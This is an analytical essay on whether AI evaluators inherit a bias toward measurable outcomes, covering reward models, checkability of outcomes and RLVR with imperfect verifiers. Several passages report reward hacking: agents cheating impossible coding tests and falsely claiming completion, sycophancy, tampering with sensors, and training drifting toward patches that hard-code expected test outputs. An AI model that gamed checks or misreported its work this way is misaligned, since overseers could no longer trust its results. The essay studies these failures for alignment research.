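# How checkable an outcome is, and when AI evaluators inherit a bias toward what can be measured

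## The objection that AI evaluators inherit a preference for what can be measured

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges how good an action, a plan or a piece of work is. Developers already use evaluators to grade the answers of other AI systems. Some researchers hope evaluators can also judge outcomes that are distant or difficult to measure, such as whether a law will leave a country better off in twenty years or whether an argument for a system's safety holds up. They want to address an older worry that machine learning works much better for goals that can be measured quickly and easily. According to the circularity objection, this can't work because developers have to train the evaluator too, and they have only measurable things to train it on. The objection is a good one, but it is much stronger for some outcomes than for others.

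### How a training signal makes an evaluator

Suppose a software company wants an evaluator for patches, which are small changes to a program. The company collects 10,000 old patches, runs its automated tests on each, and labels a patch 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. It then trains a model that reads a patch and outputs a number between 0 and 1. When the model outputs 0.3 for a patch labeled 1, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that it scores this patch and similar ones higher next time. After enough corrections, the model predicts fairly well whether a patch will pass the tests, even for patches outside the 10,000.

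The labels here are the training signal, the scores or labels developers use to adjust a model. Running the tests is a check, a procedure that determines whether a judgement was right, at least with known error. The result of the best available check is the ground truth for scoring the evaluator's judgements.

The company presumably also wants patches that another programmer can still read and modify in two years, but no label records that. The test result is therefore ground truth for whether a patch passes, but only a proxy for whether the patch is good. A claim that the evaluator is 95% accurate means little until one knows whether it refers to predicting test results or to judging quality.

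The University of Bonn (2023) notes that a learning system's objective function, the formula that rates its options, is by definition a proxy for what people want from the system. Some gap between the two therefore comes with the method. The gap causes trouble when someone optimizes hard for the proxy. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, gives the example of Hanoi, where officials paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. People cut off the tails, and the rat population grew.

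Developers first train language models to predict the next word in existing text, where the word that actually follows serves as the label. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Those answers need scores, but *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that no single objective number represents the value of a piece of text. In practice an evaluator, called a reward model in this role, often supplies the score, and its mistakes then become part of the next system's training.

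### Christiano's argument about trial and error

The best-known statement of the worry that AI evaluators are supposed to address is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Part I opens by contrasting two goals, getting Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. For the first, one can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Either technique works for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. Trial and error won't work for the second, because no result comes back soon enough to show which attempts helped. Christiano draws the same contrast with other pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising someone's reported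 life satisfaction and helping them live well.

He argues that people already find easily measured goals easier to pursue than other goals, and that machine learning widens the gap by searching over vastly more strategies. Institutions will respond by building proxies for what they care about, and these will work for a while and then stop serving their purpose. A police force that optimises for few complaints and a strong reported sense of security could eventually get both by hiding its failures.

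Christiano writes that, for some time, people will notice bad proxies and repair them. As the whole system grows more complex, the repair work becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and needs its own trial and error against some easily measured objective, perhaps over a longer timescale. The repairs then rely on a proxy too, which is the part of the argument that matters most for evaluators. Work on reward models offers a small present-day analogue. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that correcting a reward model for one known bias, such as a taste for long answers, can shift the optimisation onto other proxies that correlate with the old one. A fixed set of audit cases can fail to reveal this, giving identical results for a successful correction and a failed one. Those cases differ from the answers a model produces when it trains against the corrected score.

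Christiano's post describes a scenario and reports no experiments. Its claim that machine learning favours easy-to-measure goals assumes that nobody has satisfactorily solved intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. This assumption is easy to miss, but *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) makes it explicit in a step-by-step restatement of Part I. In the comments, Christiano says that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

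### The proposal, and why it looks circular

AI systems may be able to help people judge outcomes that they can't judge unaided. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out one way to do this, called recursive reward modeling. Developers first train an agent on a task that users can judge, with a reward model that learns from the users' feedback. For a harder task, such as writing a long piece of fiction, assistants help the user evaluate the result. One summarises the plot, another checks spelling and grammar, and another assesses the flow of the prose. Developers also train each assistant by reward modeling, on its own narrower task. The proposal assumes that judging outcomes is easier than producing the behaviour. If so, the procedure can repeat, with each generation of agents helping to evaluate a more capable one.

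It isn't hard to see where a sceptic will press. The spelling assistant has something to be right or wrong about. The assistant for the flow of the prose learned from somebody's opinion of flow, and if that opinion was bad, no amount of stacking assistants on top of one another obviously improves it. Put generally, the circularity objection runs:

1. An evaluator's training signal shapes its judgements.
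2. A training signal exists only where somebody runs a check.
3. On matters that nobody checked, the evaluator's judgements follow from what training rewarded on matters that somebody did check.

Therefore its judgements favour the checkable, and it can't correct a bias toward measurable goals.

This numbered form is a reconstruction that combines Christiano's remark about repairing proxies with later work on supervision, and none of the works discussed here states it in these words. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, make the closest published argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which discusses plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents. They worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such tasks, they argue, a human reviewer's approval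 doesn't indicate that the work is correct, so training on approval isn't enough. It may even do harm, since optimising for approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

However, Bowkis and colleagues do not go as far as the circularity objection. They see two remaining options. Developers can train on easier tasks and rely on the ability carrying over (generalisation), or they can improve the signal on the hard task itself, for example by splitting it into parts that people can supervise (scalable oversight). Bowkis and colleagues consider both unsolved, but they do not claim that both must fail.

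The last step of the reconstruction also has a gap. Premise 3 is that judgements on unchecked matters depend on training about checked ones, but this dependence needn't produce bias. A model trained on sums with known answers may, because of that training, correctly add numbers whose sum nobody has worked out. This is called transfer, meaning correct performance on unchecked questions that results from training on checked ones. The objection's conclusion follows only if the model carries over the wrong thing from its training. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between outcomes.

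### Could a more general intelligence escape it?

Tobias Baumann made the main opposing case in a comment under Christiano's post. He argued that people, and especially organisations, also optimise for what they can easily measure, so the problem isn't unique to machines. If present systems cannot pursue goals that are hard to measure, he sees this as a limitation of current machine learning that a generally intelligent system wouldn't necessarily have.

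Christiano conceded much of this. He agreed that AI doesn't necessarily have an advantage at easily measured goals, and said he was describing what seemed most likely to go wrong. He reasoned that "machine learning" largely refers to techniques that try many things and do more of what works, or that pick whatever a model predicts will work. He added that getting past this would, in some real sense, require solving alignment.

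The two positions are closer than they look. Baumann's point concerns what a system could do. Christiano's concerns which system developers end up with, given that they select among candidates by results. A model might have an excellent grasp of what makes code readable in two years' time and still give high scores to whatever passed the tests, because that is what its training asked for. More intelligence helps with the grasp and does nothing directly about the selection. (Christiano and Richard Ngo later argued over how this plays out for goals with a long delay.)

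Another exchange in the same thread is more relevant to evaluators. Carl Shulman suggested that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo much of the damage. The commenter SoerenMind replied that this would most plausibly work if the systems produced solutions people could check, in which case human supervision would have been relatively easy anyway. That seems right when anyone can run the check, but it seems less convincing when people can recognise a good solution, with some effort, that they could never have found themselves.

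### Three forms of the inherited bias

"The evaluator inherits the bias" can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

**Missing competence** means that the evaluator never learned to judge what nobody checked. For example, the company's evaluator gives scores for readability in two years that are close to noise. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that automated evaluators may fail to score answers reliably on tasks they can't solve themselves, which is evidence against the assumption that judging is easier than producing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems also seem to "barely try at all" when producing work that is very hard to check, especially conceptual writing. This is one author's impression from use, and the author is unsure of the cause.

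**Substitution** means that an evaluator asked about something unchecked in effect answers a checkable question instead. The readability score ends up measuring whether the patch has tidy comments and looks professional. Unlike noise, such scores are consistent, and they may match human reviewers' first impressions, so people trust them more than they should. The risk remains even when the evaluator learns from experts' judgments. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which argues that choosing the better of two answers is a poor proxy for clinical safety, warns that fluency, formatting or a confident tone can influence which answer wins. An evaluator that learned from those choices would presumably learn to reward polish as well as good medicine. The agents that evaluators grade show something similar. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, on coding tasks that are impossible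 to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

**Misweighting** means the evaluator judges each part of an outcome correctly but gives the checkable part too much weight in the verdict. The company's evaluator rates test results and readability accurately when asked about each separately, but its overall grade depends almost entirely on the tests.

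A model by Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, makes misweighting precise. It adapts an economic result of Holmström and Milgrom from 1991, that people with several duties shift their effort toward the ones their employer can measure. An AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work. The designer values quality $i$ with weight $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards it with weight $r_i$ if it covers that quality at all. The agent then behaves as if the weights were

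$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \quad \text{(covered)}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda)w_i \quad \text{(not covered)},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, says how far the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the designer's own goal. Take two qualities of equal value, one covered and one not, with $w_1 = w_2 = r_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The effective weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the covered quality, where the designer would have wanted an even split. Misweighting can also arise between two covered qualities. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy this way: raters who struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one end up rewarding pleasantness beyond its value.

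The model describes an agent's effort, but the same weights could equally apply to an evaluator's verdict. Wang and Huang call the distortion a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. I'd rely on that claim less than the proof seems to justify, because their model assumes that each quality depends only on the effort put into it. This rules out transfer, where getting better at one quality improves another, and whether transfer happens is the point in dispute.

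### Where the premises are true, and how true

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 2, that a signal exists only where somebody runs a check, is true almost by definition, but how much it excludes varies greatly. It excludes nothing when the outcome is passing tests. Even outcomes that are hard to define can sometimes be checked. As Bowkis and colleagues observe, people can't say exactly what makes an image contain a bus, yet they label such images reliably. The company's data had no label for readability after two years, but the company could look at patches from five years ago and see which ones gave later programmers trouble. The premise excludes the most where checks are too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the same institute, singles out tasks of this kind. Directly testing whether an advanced system would cause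 serious harm, for example, would require giving it an opportunity to cause that harm.

Premise 2 already affects researchers who use AI systems for alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures and states that its results apply to tasks measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. It checked whether the fixes preserved the models' abilities in only three areas: mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. It acknowledges that the fixes may have harmed abilities it didn't measure.

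The kind of signal matters as well as its presence. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) contrasts evaluators that learn from approval with evaluators that learn from outcomes. Whatever pleases the rater will fool an approval-based evaluator. An outcome-based evaluator can be fooled only through the narrower gap between the outcome and its measurement, because flattery doesn't change the outcome. This advantage is available only once the outcome has happened.

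Premise 3, about what carries over, is the least certain. Taken literally, it ignores training on existing text. Programmers have written a great deal about readable code, and a language model learns from this even if nobody labels a single patch for readability. What people wrote may or may not be true, but it teaches the model more than which patches pass tests. How well this knowledge carries over to an evaluator's verdicts depends on how closely the unchecked question resembles the checked ones, and on whether anyone can measure the transfer. The company can measure it by waiting two years or studying its old patches. For the safety of an advanced system, developers have to predict it, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. So before asking how good an evaluator is, one has to ask whether its verdict can be checked easily, with great effort, only after a long delay, or not at all.

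## Sorting an outcome by the kind of check it allows

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to fund a preschool programme for four-year-olds, and it asks an AI evaluator how good the programme is. "Good" could mean that the children know many words at the end of term, that the programme taught them words they wouldn't otherwise have learned, that it raises their earnings at forty, or that it gave them a childhood they will later be glad to have had. The evaluator can produce a score for each of these, but the council can't tell from the scores alone which ones to trust, because that depends on what someone could do to find out that a score was wrong.

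### Four questions

To sort an outcome, one can ask, in this order:

1. Does any procedure exist that would settle the matter, at least with known error?
2. What does one run of it cost?
3. When does the result arrive, compared with when developers train the evaluator and when somebody has to act on its verdict?
4. Will anybody actually run it, even on a sample of cases?

An outcome counts as never checked if no procedure for checking it exists, or if one exists but nobody will run it, however easy it would be. Otherwise, the outcome is long delayed if the result comes after the decision and too late for any normal round of training. If the result comes in time, the outcome is cheap and quick when developers can afford to check many thousands of cases, and possible but costly when they can afford to check only a few. Outcomes whose checks are both expensive and slow count as long delayed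 here, because more money can't shorten a wait such as the years until a child turns forty.

A procedure is a check only if there is good reason to think that its result bears on the question, because a procedure can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example in the comments under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by Joe Carlsmith. Wentworth wanted to know how long the body takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals after nerve cells release them, and he found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would probably reproduce its figure. Wentworth attributes the difference to a false assumption that one set of experimenters never noticed they were making.

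The price of a check is easy to confuse with how much work it takes relative to producing the answer. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post with a similar sorting of tasks, compares the work of checking an answer with the work of producing it. Running a program is much easier than writing it, whereas verifying a translation properly requires translating the passage again. But a check can take as much work as the task and still be inexpensive. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on why AI improves faster at some tasks than at others, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. Checking the sum takes the same work as computing it, but a computer does it instantly. Price is the relevant measure for sorting outcomes because it determines how many checks a developer can buy.

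The difficulty of checking relative to solving matters for a different decision: whether to use a second AI system as the checker. *LLM's Verification Problem* calls this a "circular design" when checking is nearly as hard as solving, since it's unclear why the second system would be more credible than the first. That seems a little too pessimistic. If two systems each mistranslate 10% of passages and their errors are independent, they are both wrong on only 1%. But systems with similar training data probably make many of the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they're right.

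Preparation can also make checking easier. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that anyone with the answer key can mark a competition maths problem, and that a good set of test cases replaces a tedious reading of the code. Marking can still take some work even with a key. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates answers that a simple rule can grade from those where the grader has to reason about whether two expressions are equivalent.

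### The preschool, question by question

The council's four outcomes fall into four different classes.

| Outcome | Does a procedure exist? | Cost of one run | When the result arrives | Will anybody run it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary at the end of term | Yes, a standard test | About 15 minutes per child | Within months | Yes, for every child | Cheap and quick |
| Effect on vocabulary, against a randomised comparison group | Yes, a lottery for places, then the same test | Several hundred children | About a year after the lottery | Perhaps once | Possible but costly |
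| Earnings at forty | Yes, tax records | Low, given the children's names | After 36 years | Perhaps, if somebody keeps the names | Long delayed |
| A good childhood by the child's own later lights | No, an interview only records an opinion | Low | After decades, with different answers at different ages | Some interviews, but no check | Never checked |

The first two rows use the same vocabulary test, so it may seem odd that they belong to different classes. The difference is in how much one run consumes. To detect an effect of size $\delta$ on a test where children's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each of the two groups needs roughly

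$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

children. The two constants correspond to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the programme adds 3, then $n$ is about 392, and the trial needs 784 children. Their results give 784 labels to a model that predicts children's vocabulary scores. A model that predicts whether preschool programmes work gets one label.

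Checking the programme's effect on earnings at forty requires a comparison group as well as a 36-year wait and a list of incomes. The council can only create that group now, by using a lottery to hand out the places. If it skips the lottery, the check will be much weaker, and nobody will be able to fix that later.

The last outcome, whether the children had a good childhood, remains unchecked even if the council's successors ask them about it as adults. The answers would be worth having, and what people will say at forty is an outcome that can be checked after a long delay. But people judge their childhood with tastes that the childhood helped to form, and someone who resented the place at fifteen may be grateful for it at forty. No procedure settles which of those answers is right.

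### What could be checked and what somebody checks

"Checkable in principle" is a tempting place to draw the line. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, does something close to this by asking what information would determine the right output. Let $H(Y)$ be the total uncertainty about the right output $Y$, and $I(X;Y)$ the part of it that the input $X$ removes. The ratio

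$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

is then a ceiling on reliability, in this information-theoretic sense, that no model can exceed, whatever its size. The gap that remains has two parts, $1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$. Further information could close $\delta_r$. Nothing closes $\delta_u$, because it comes from matters such as taste that have no fixed answer.

For example, suppose a task has 10 bits of uncertainty. The prompt removes 6, a missing document would remove 3, and the last bit depends on taste. The ceiling is 0.6 without the document and 0.9 with it. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both gaps are zero, ideally verifiable if only $\delta_u$ is zero, and unverifiable otherwise.

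This usefully separates missing facts from missing standards, but it doesn't account for how much money or effort a check takes, or when it can be done. Medical diagnosis is Majumdar's example of an ideally verifiable task, since more tests could settle it. A question that a quick search would answer belongs to the same class, and presumably so do earnings at forty. Someone deciding whether to rely on an evaluator needs to distinguish these cases.

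The category also includes many outcomes that people could check but never will. *LLM's Verification Problem* describes a model that extracts one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files. Anyone can verify any of the numbers by opening the file, but nobody is going to open a million files. If nobody opens any, the accuracy of the extraction is never checked, just as if there were no way to check it. If someone instead checks 500 files chosen at random and finds 25 wrong numbers, the error rate for the whole million is probably between 3% and 7%. An audit sample is a set of cases like this, ideally random, on which somebody actually runs a costly check. It moves the outcome from never checked to possible but costly. Of the four questions, the last has the answer that an organisation can most easily change.

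An outcome's class can change for other reasons too. In the 1930s, philosophers used mountains on the far side of the moon as an example of something verifiable in principle but not in practice. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959.

### Why outcomes go unchecked

Often the reason is dull. The check would cost money, and nobody is responsible for running it. Other obstacles are harder to remove.

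An outcome is often hard to check because the other option was not taken. If a council opens a preschool, nobody sees how the same children would have turned out without it. Assigning places by lottery lets the council estimate the preschool's average effect on a group, but not its effect on any single child. Christiano notes more generally that randomised experiments give a probabilistic check on what someone would do, but only under conditions the experimenter can create. A country, for example, can't assign its constitution by lottery.

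The fact to be checked may also be inside a mind or a model. A visitor can write down what a child says about preschool but has to infer how the child feels there. Developers can read every number inside an AI system and still be unable to tell whether the reason it gave for a verdict was the one that produced the verdict.

Sometimes the test would be a disaster, as with giving an advanced AI system the chance to cause serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers must then rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internals and experiments on models built to have a known flaw. Researchers also have to judge how much these proxies reveal about the real system, and nobody can safely test that judgement directly.

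With tampering, someone runs a check but gets the wrong answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions interfere with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The algorithm can find such actions without any intent to deceive, because it ranks plans by their predicted footage. A teacher who drills the children on the forty words in the vocabulary test does the same thing on a small scale. Tampering is arguably the most dangerous obstacle to sorting outcomes, because the council would classify vocabulary as cheap and quick to check and never reconsider it.

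Finally, there may be no agreed standard, which is Majumdar's $\delta_u$. He argues from published test scores that this limit is real. On most writing benchmarks, the best models have similar scores well below the maximum, whereas on maths benchmarks where the top scores have converged, those scores are nearly perfect. This pattern fits his account, but unreliable graders or a weakness that current models share would also produce it.

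The labelling of bus pictures lacked only a written standard. The harder cases, which lack an agreed one, are Bowkis and colleagues' hard-to-supervise tasks and what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which experiments and formal methods do little to evaluate.

### Checks for training, for validation and for a decision

A check can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Developers need checks to train an evaluator and to validate it, which means finding out how often it's right. Whoever acts on a verdict would also like to check that particular verdict first.

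Training needs by far the most scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the model produces a group of answers to each question, and each answer's reward depends on how its score compares with the rest of the group. With 10,000 questions and eight answers to each, one pass through the questions takes 80,000 scores, which is far too many to get by running a preschool trial for each.

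*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the result ranks solutions by degree.

The "law" in the essay's title is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The essay offers this as a rule of thumb and supports it by observing that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. In one of its examples, the only obstacle to verification is speed. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a similar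 limit in healthcare and business applications, where evaluation relies on experts or large AI judges, whose cost limits how far developers can scale up training.

Validation needs far fewer checks, and they can be slow. If an evaluator is right on 80 of 100 randomly drawn cases, its accuracy on cases of that kind is probably between 72% and 88%. That estimate is often precise enough to decide whether to use the evaluator at all. It is reliable only if the developers kept those cases out of training and the cases resemble those the evaluator will face.

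*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows both uses. The study trained models on medical, financial and legal questions, with cheap AI verifiers supplying the rewards. It tried 52 models as medical verifiers and kept 12 for further study. Separate "golden" verifiers then scored the trained models on only 140 medical tasks and 53 to 55 tasks in each of the other two fields. Repeating the evaluation with a different golden verifier required no new training, so a better standard can be applied to an existing model at modest cost. But even a golden verifier grades only the text of an answer, so the outcome for a patient who follows the advice needs a separate check.

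A decision needs only one check, but that check has to concern the case at hand and come before the decision, so delay is most harmful here. The council could test an evaluator's earnings predictions on preschool programmes from forty years ago, if any of them kept a comparison group and the tax records survive. There would be too few such programmes to train an evaluator, but perhaps enough to expose a useless one. The council still couldn't check the evaluator's verdict on the new programme before voting. It would have to rely on the evaluator's record and assume that preschools still affect children in much the same way.

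Whether a result arrives in time depends partly on how long people will wait for it. If the council is willing to postpone the citywide decision, it could run a pilot as a middle option, assigning the first year's places by lottery to learn the effect on vocabulary before paying for the whole city.

### Checks that work in one direction

In the thread under Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth imagines asking an AI system whether a research paper is missing any key conceptual piece. If the system names one, he can usually confirm that it's missing, but if the system replies that the paper looks good, he can't confirm that nothing is missing. The check is one-sided because it can show an error but can't show that there is none. Wentworth adds that he already runs into this problem when a model praises one of his ideas without mentioning that it contains a serious confusion.

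The reply that nothing is missing is hard to confirm because it is a claim about everything that could have been in the paper. *Falsifiable, Not Verifiable*, a self-published essay on scientific method, illustrates the same problem with the standard example of swans. A million white swans don't establish that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim.

One-sided checks are easy to mistake for complete ones. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Instagram as an example of a website that takes engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can find a broken page, but probably won't find a security hole or a fault that appears only when a million people are online. Similarly, an inspector who visits the preschool may find a locked fire exit, but finding no such hazard doesn't show that the preschool is safe. People can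 check each problem an evaluator reports, but they mostly can't check a report of "no problems found".

Some checks can confirm a claim but not refute it. If a formal proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement holds, but Yang and colleagues note that running out of time doesn't show that the statement is false. The checker's acceptance also doesn't show that the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

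Even a one-sided check allows comparisons. Another commenter in the thread suggests a lower bar for AI researchers, that they not be much worse than humans at raising important considerations. One could give the same fifty papers to an evaluator and a panel of experts, then count the gaps each side finds that a third party confirms. If the experts find 45 and the evaluator finds 30, the evaluator missed at least 15 of the gaps the experts caught. If the counts are reversed, the evaluator is probably the better reviewer, although both sides may have missed many more gaps.

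### Accessible information and levels of supervision

The four classes describe only checks, but an evaluator might still be right about things that nobody checks. In 2020 Christiano proposed a definition that takes this into account. He counts information as accessible if people can check it directly, with the help of other accessible information, or if they can get it by transfer, which means that the simplest model that supplies some accessible information also supplies it. To find everything that is accessible, one starts with what people can check unaided, adds whatever these two methods yield, and repeats until they yield nothing new. All other information is inaccessible.

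In Christiano's examples, what Alice will say is accessible, but what she is thinking may not be. Similarly, what a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much money its owner really has may not be. Long-range forecasts are harder to classify. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow were to simulate physics accurately, the same simulation might also predict next year. Christiano doubted this kind of transfer and didn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

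He also remarked that some things are easier to check than others, but for simplicity his definition counts anything people can test even once during training as accessible. A preschool trial that a city runs once therefore counts as accessible, just as the vocabulary test does, although the trial gives one label and the test gives hundreds. The larger difference from the four classes is that he includes transfer. That makes sense in a theory of what people could ever learn from a model, but it's less helpful to the council. The council wants to know whether this evaluator's skill carries over from vocabulary to earnings, so it can't assume the answer when it sorts the outcome.

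Yang and colleagues classify something else again, the source of the training signal. Their survey has five levels:

- At L0, a person supplies an answer or judgement for each training case.
- At L1, developers build human criteria into a reusable evaluator.
- At L2, the reward comes mainly from other sources, such as the model's own confidence, agreement among its answers, a stored reference or the result of running a program.
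- At L3, the system also generates or selects its own tasks and environments.
- At L4, tasks, rewards and the model all develop together, while people set the aims and safety limits and provide independent oversight.

A higher level means less continuing human work, not better evidence, and the authors say explicitly that the levels don't measure reliability. An answer key for the vocabulary test and a psychologist's opinion on whether a child is having a good childhood would both be L0 supervision, even though they are at opposite ends when outcomes are sorted by the kind of check they allow.

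L2 is just as mixed. Running a program tests it against something outside the model, but comparing the model's answers with each other does not. In one method that the survey describes, the model answers a question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the majority. If seven of ten attempts give 12 and three give 15, then 12 earns the reward, even if the right answer is 15. The model gets a training signal here without anyone checking its answers, so the second premise of the circularity objection, that a signal exists only where somebody runs a check, isn't strictly true.

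Training a model to agree with its own majority answer doesn't help the case for AI evaluators much. According to the survey, this can improve a model at first and then collapse, as the model learns to exploit the majority. The survey also attributes the gains in maths and code from rewarding confidence to abilities the model already had. Such a signal might bring out an evaluator's existing understanding of what makes a childhood good, but it would also reinforce a popular misconception the evaluator had absorbed, and the scores during training would look equally good in both cases.

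## When checks are cheap and quick

The circularity objection is weakest for an outcome like passing a test suite, because developers can check many thousands of judgements about it as soon as a model makes them. If the software company's evaluator wrongly predicts that a patch will pass, running the tests shows this within seconds. Training can then correct the evaluator on the property it misjudged, so its skill needn't carry over from a different kind of question. The remaining problem is that the check can give wrong results and can leave out part of what people want.

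### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The usual way to train on such outcomes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program, or sometimes another AI model, checks each answer and the result becomes the reward. Researchers call whatever does the checking a verifier. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of a common version. Applied to the company's evaluator, it goes like this:

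1. The evaluator reads a patch and produces eight separate answers, each a piece of reasoning that ends in "pass" or "fail".
2. The company runs the tests, and the patch fails. Two of the eight answers end in "fail", so they earn a reward of 1. The other six earn 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The two right answers now have scores of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58.
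4. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with positive scores become more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

Because of the third step, the model learns only from differences within a group. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that round. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can strengthen reasoning the model already produces occasionally, but can't reliably create reasoning it never produces. This limitation matters little for an evaluator that answers yes or no, since even guesses are sometimes right, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

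When a check is this quick and easy, the company hardly needs an evaluator, because it can just run the tests. Evaluators trained this way matter mostly because people will want to use them on other questions.

### What random errors do to the signal

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the chance that the check passes a wrong answer, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the chance that it fails a right one. An answer that is right with probability $p$ can earn the reward in two ways. Either it's right and the check passes it, which has probability $p(1-b)$, or it's wrong and the check passes it anyway, which has probability $(1-p)a$. The expected reward is therefore

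$$E[r] = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, this is $0.1 + 0.7p$. Answers with a 30% chance of being right score 0.31 on average, and answers with a 60% chance score 0.52. A perfect check would give 0.30 and 0.60. The gap is 70% as large as with a perfect check, but the better answers still score higher, so training still favors them, but less strongly.

Rad and colleagues write $J$ for the factor $1-a-b$. In their mathematical model, wrong answers eventually die out if $J$ is positive, and errors in the check mainly affect how long this takes. If $J$ is zero, training has no direction, and if it's negative, training makes the model worse. The rescaling in step 3 changes the amount of shrinkage but not its sign. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python, its accuracy rose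 when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much error training tolerates. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, they took each problem's whole group of answers and, with a fixed probability, inverted all its test results. Training with clean results gave a score of 0.890 on 90 other problems. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one percentage point of that. It was two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

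The pattern of the errors seemed to matter as well as their number. At an error rate of 10%, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891 and inverting individual test results independently gave 0.854, though the second figure is from only two training runs. In every version, Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time the model was given a problem, so no particular kind of wrong answer could reliably earn a reward. They point out that their artificial errors therefore don't represent a verifier with persistent blind spots.

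### When training finds the errors

The formula treats $a$ as a single number, but a real check passes some kinds of wrong answer much more often than others. Suppose a model is learning to write patches and is rewarded when they pass the company's tests. Among its wrong patches, 2% just return the outputs that the tests expect, and these pass 95% of the time. The other 98% pass about 8% of the time. The average pass rate for wrong patches is still 0.1, so someone who audited the model's early patches would calculate a healthy $J$ of 0.7.

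Right patches, however, pass only 80% of the time. Patches that return canned outputs get more reward than anything else the model writes, so training makes them more common. Once nearly all the wrong patches are of this kind, $a$ is close to 0.95 and $J$ is $1 - 0.95 - 0.2 = -0.15$. The tests have not changed, but the model now writes more of the wrong answers that pass them. This drift can begin as soon as any kind of wrong answer passes more often than right answers do, even if that kind is rare at first. Rad and colleagues allow for such drift, and note that their equation gives only the direction of learning at a given moment.

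An evaluator that only predicts test results has almost no way to influence the tests, unlike a model that writes patches, which has many. The danger is therefore greater when developers use the evaluator to score another model in training, because that model can search for patches the evaluator overrates.

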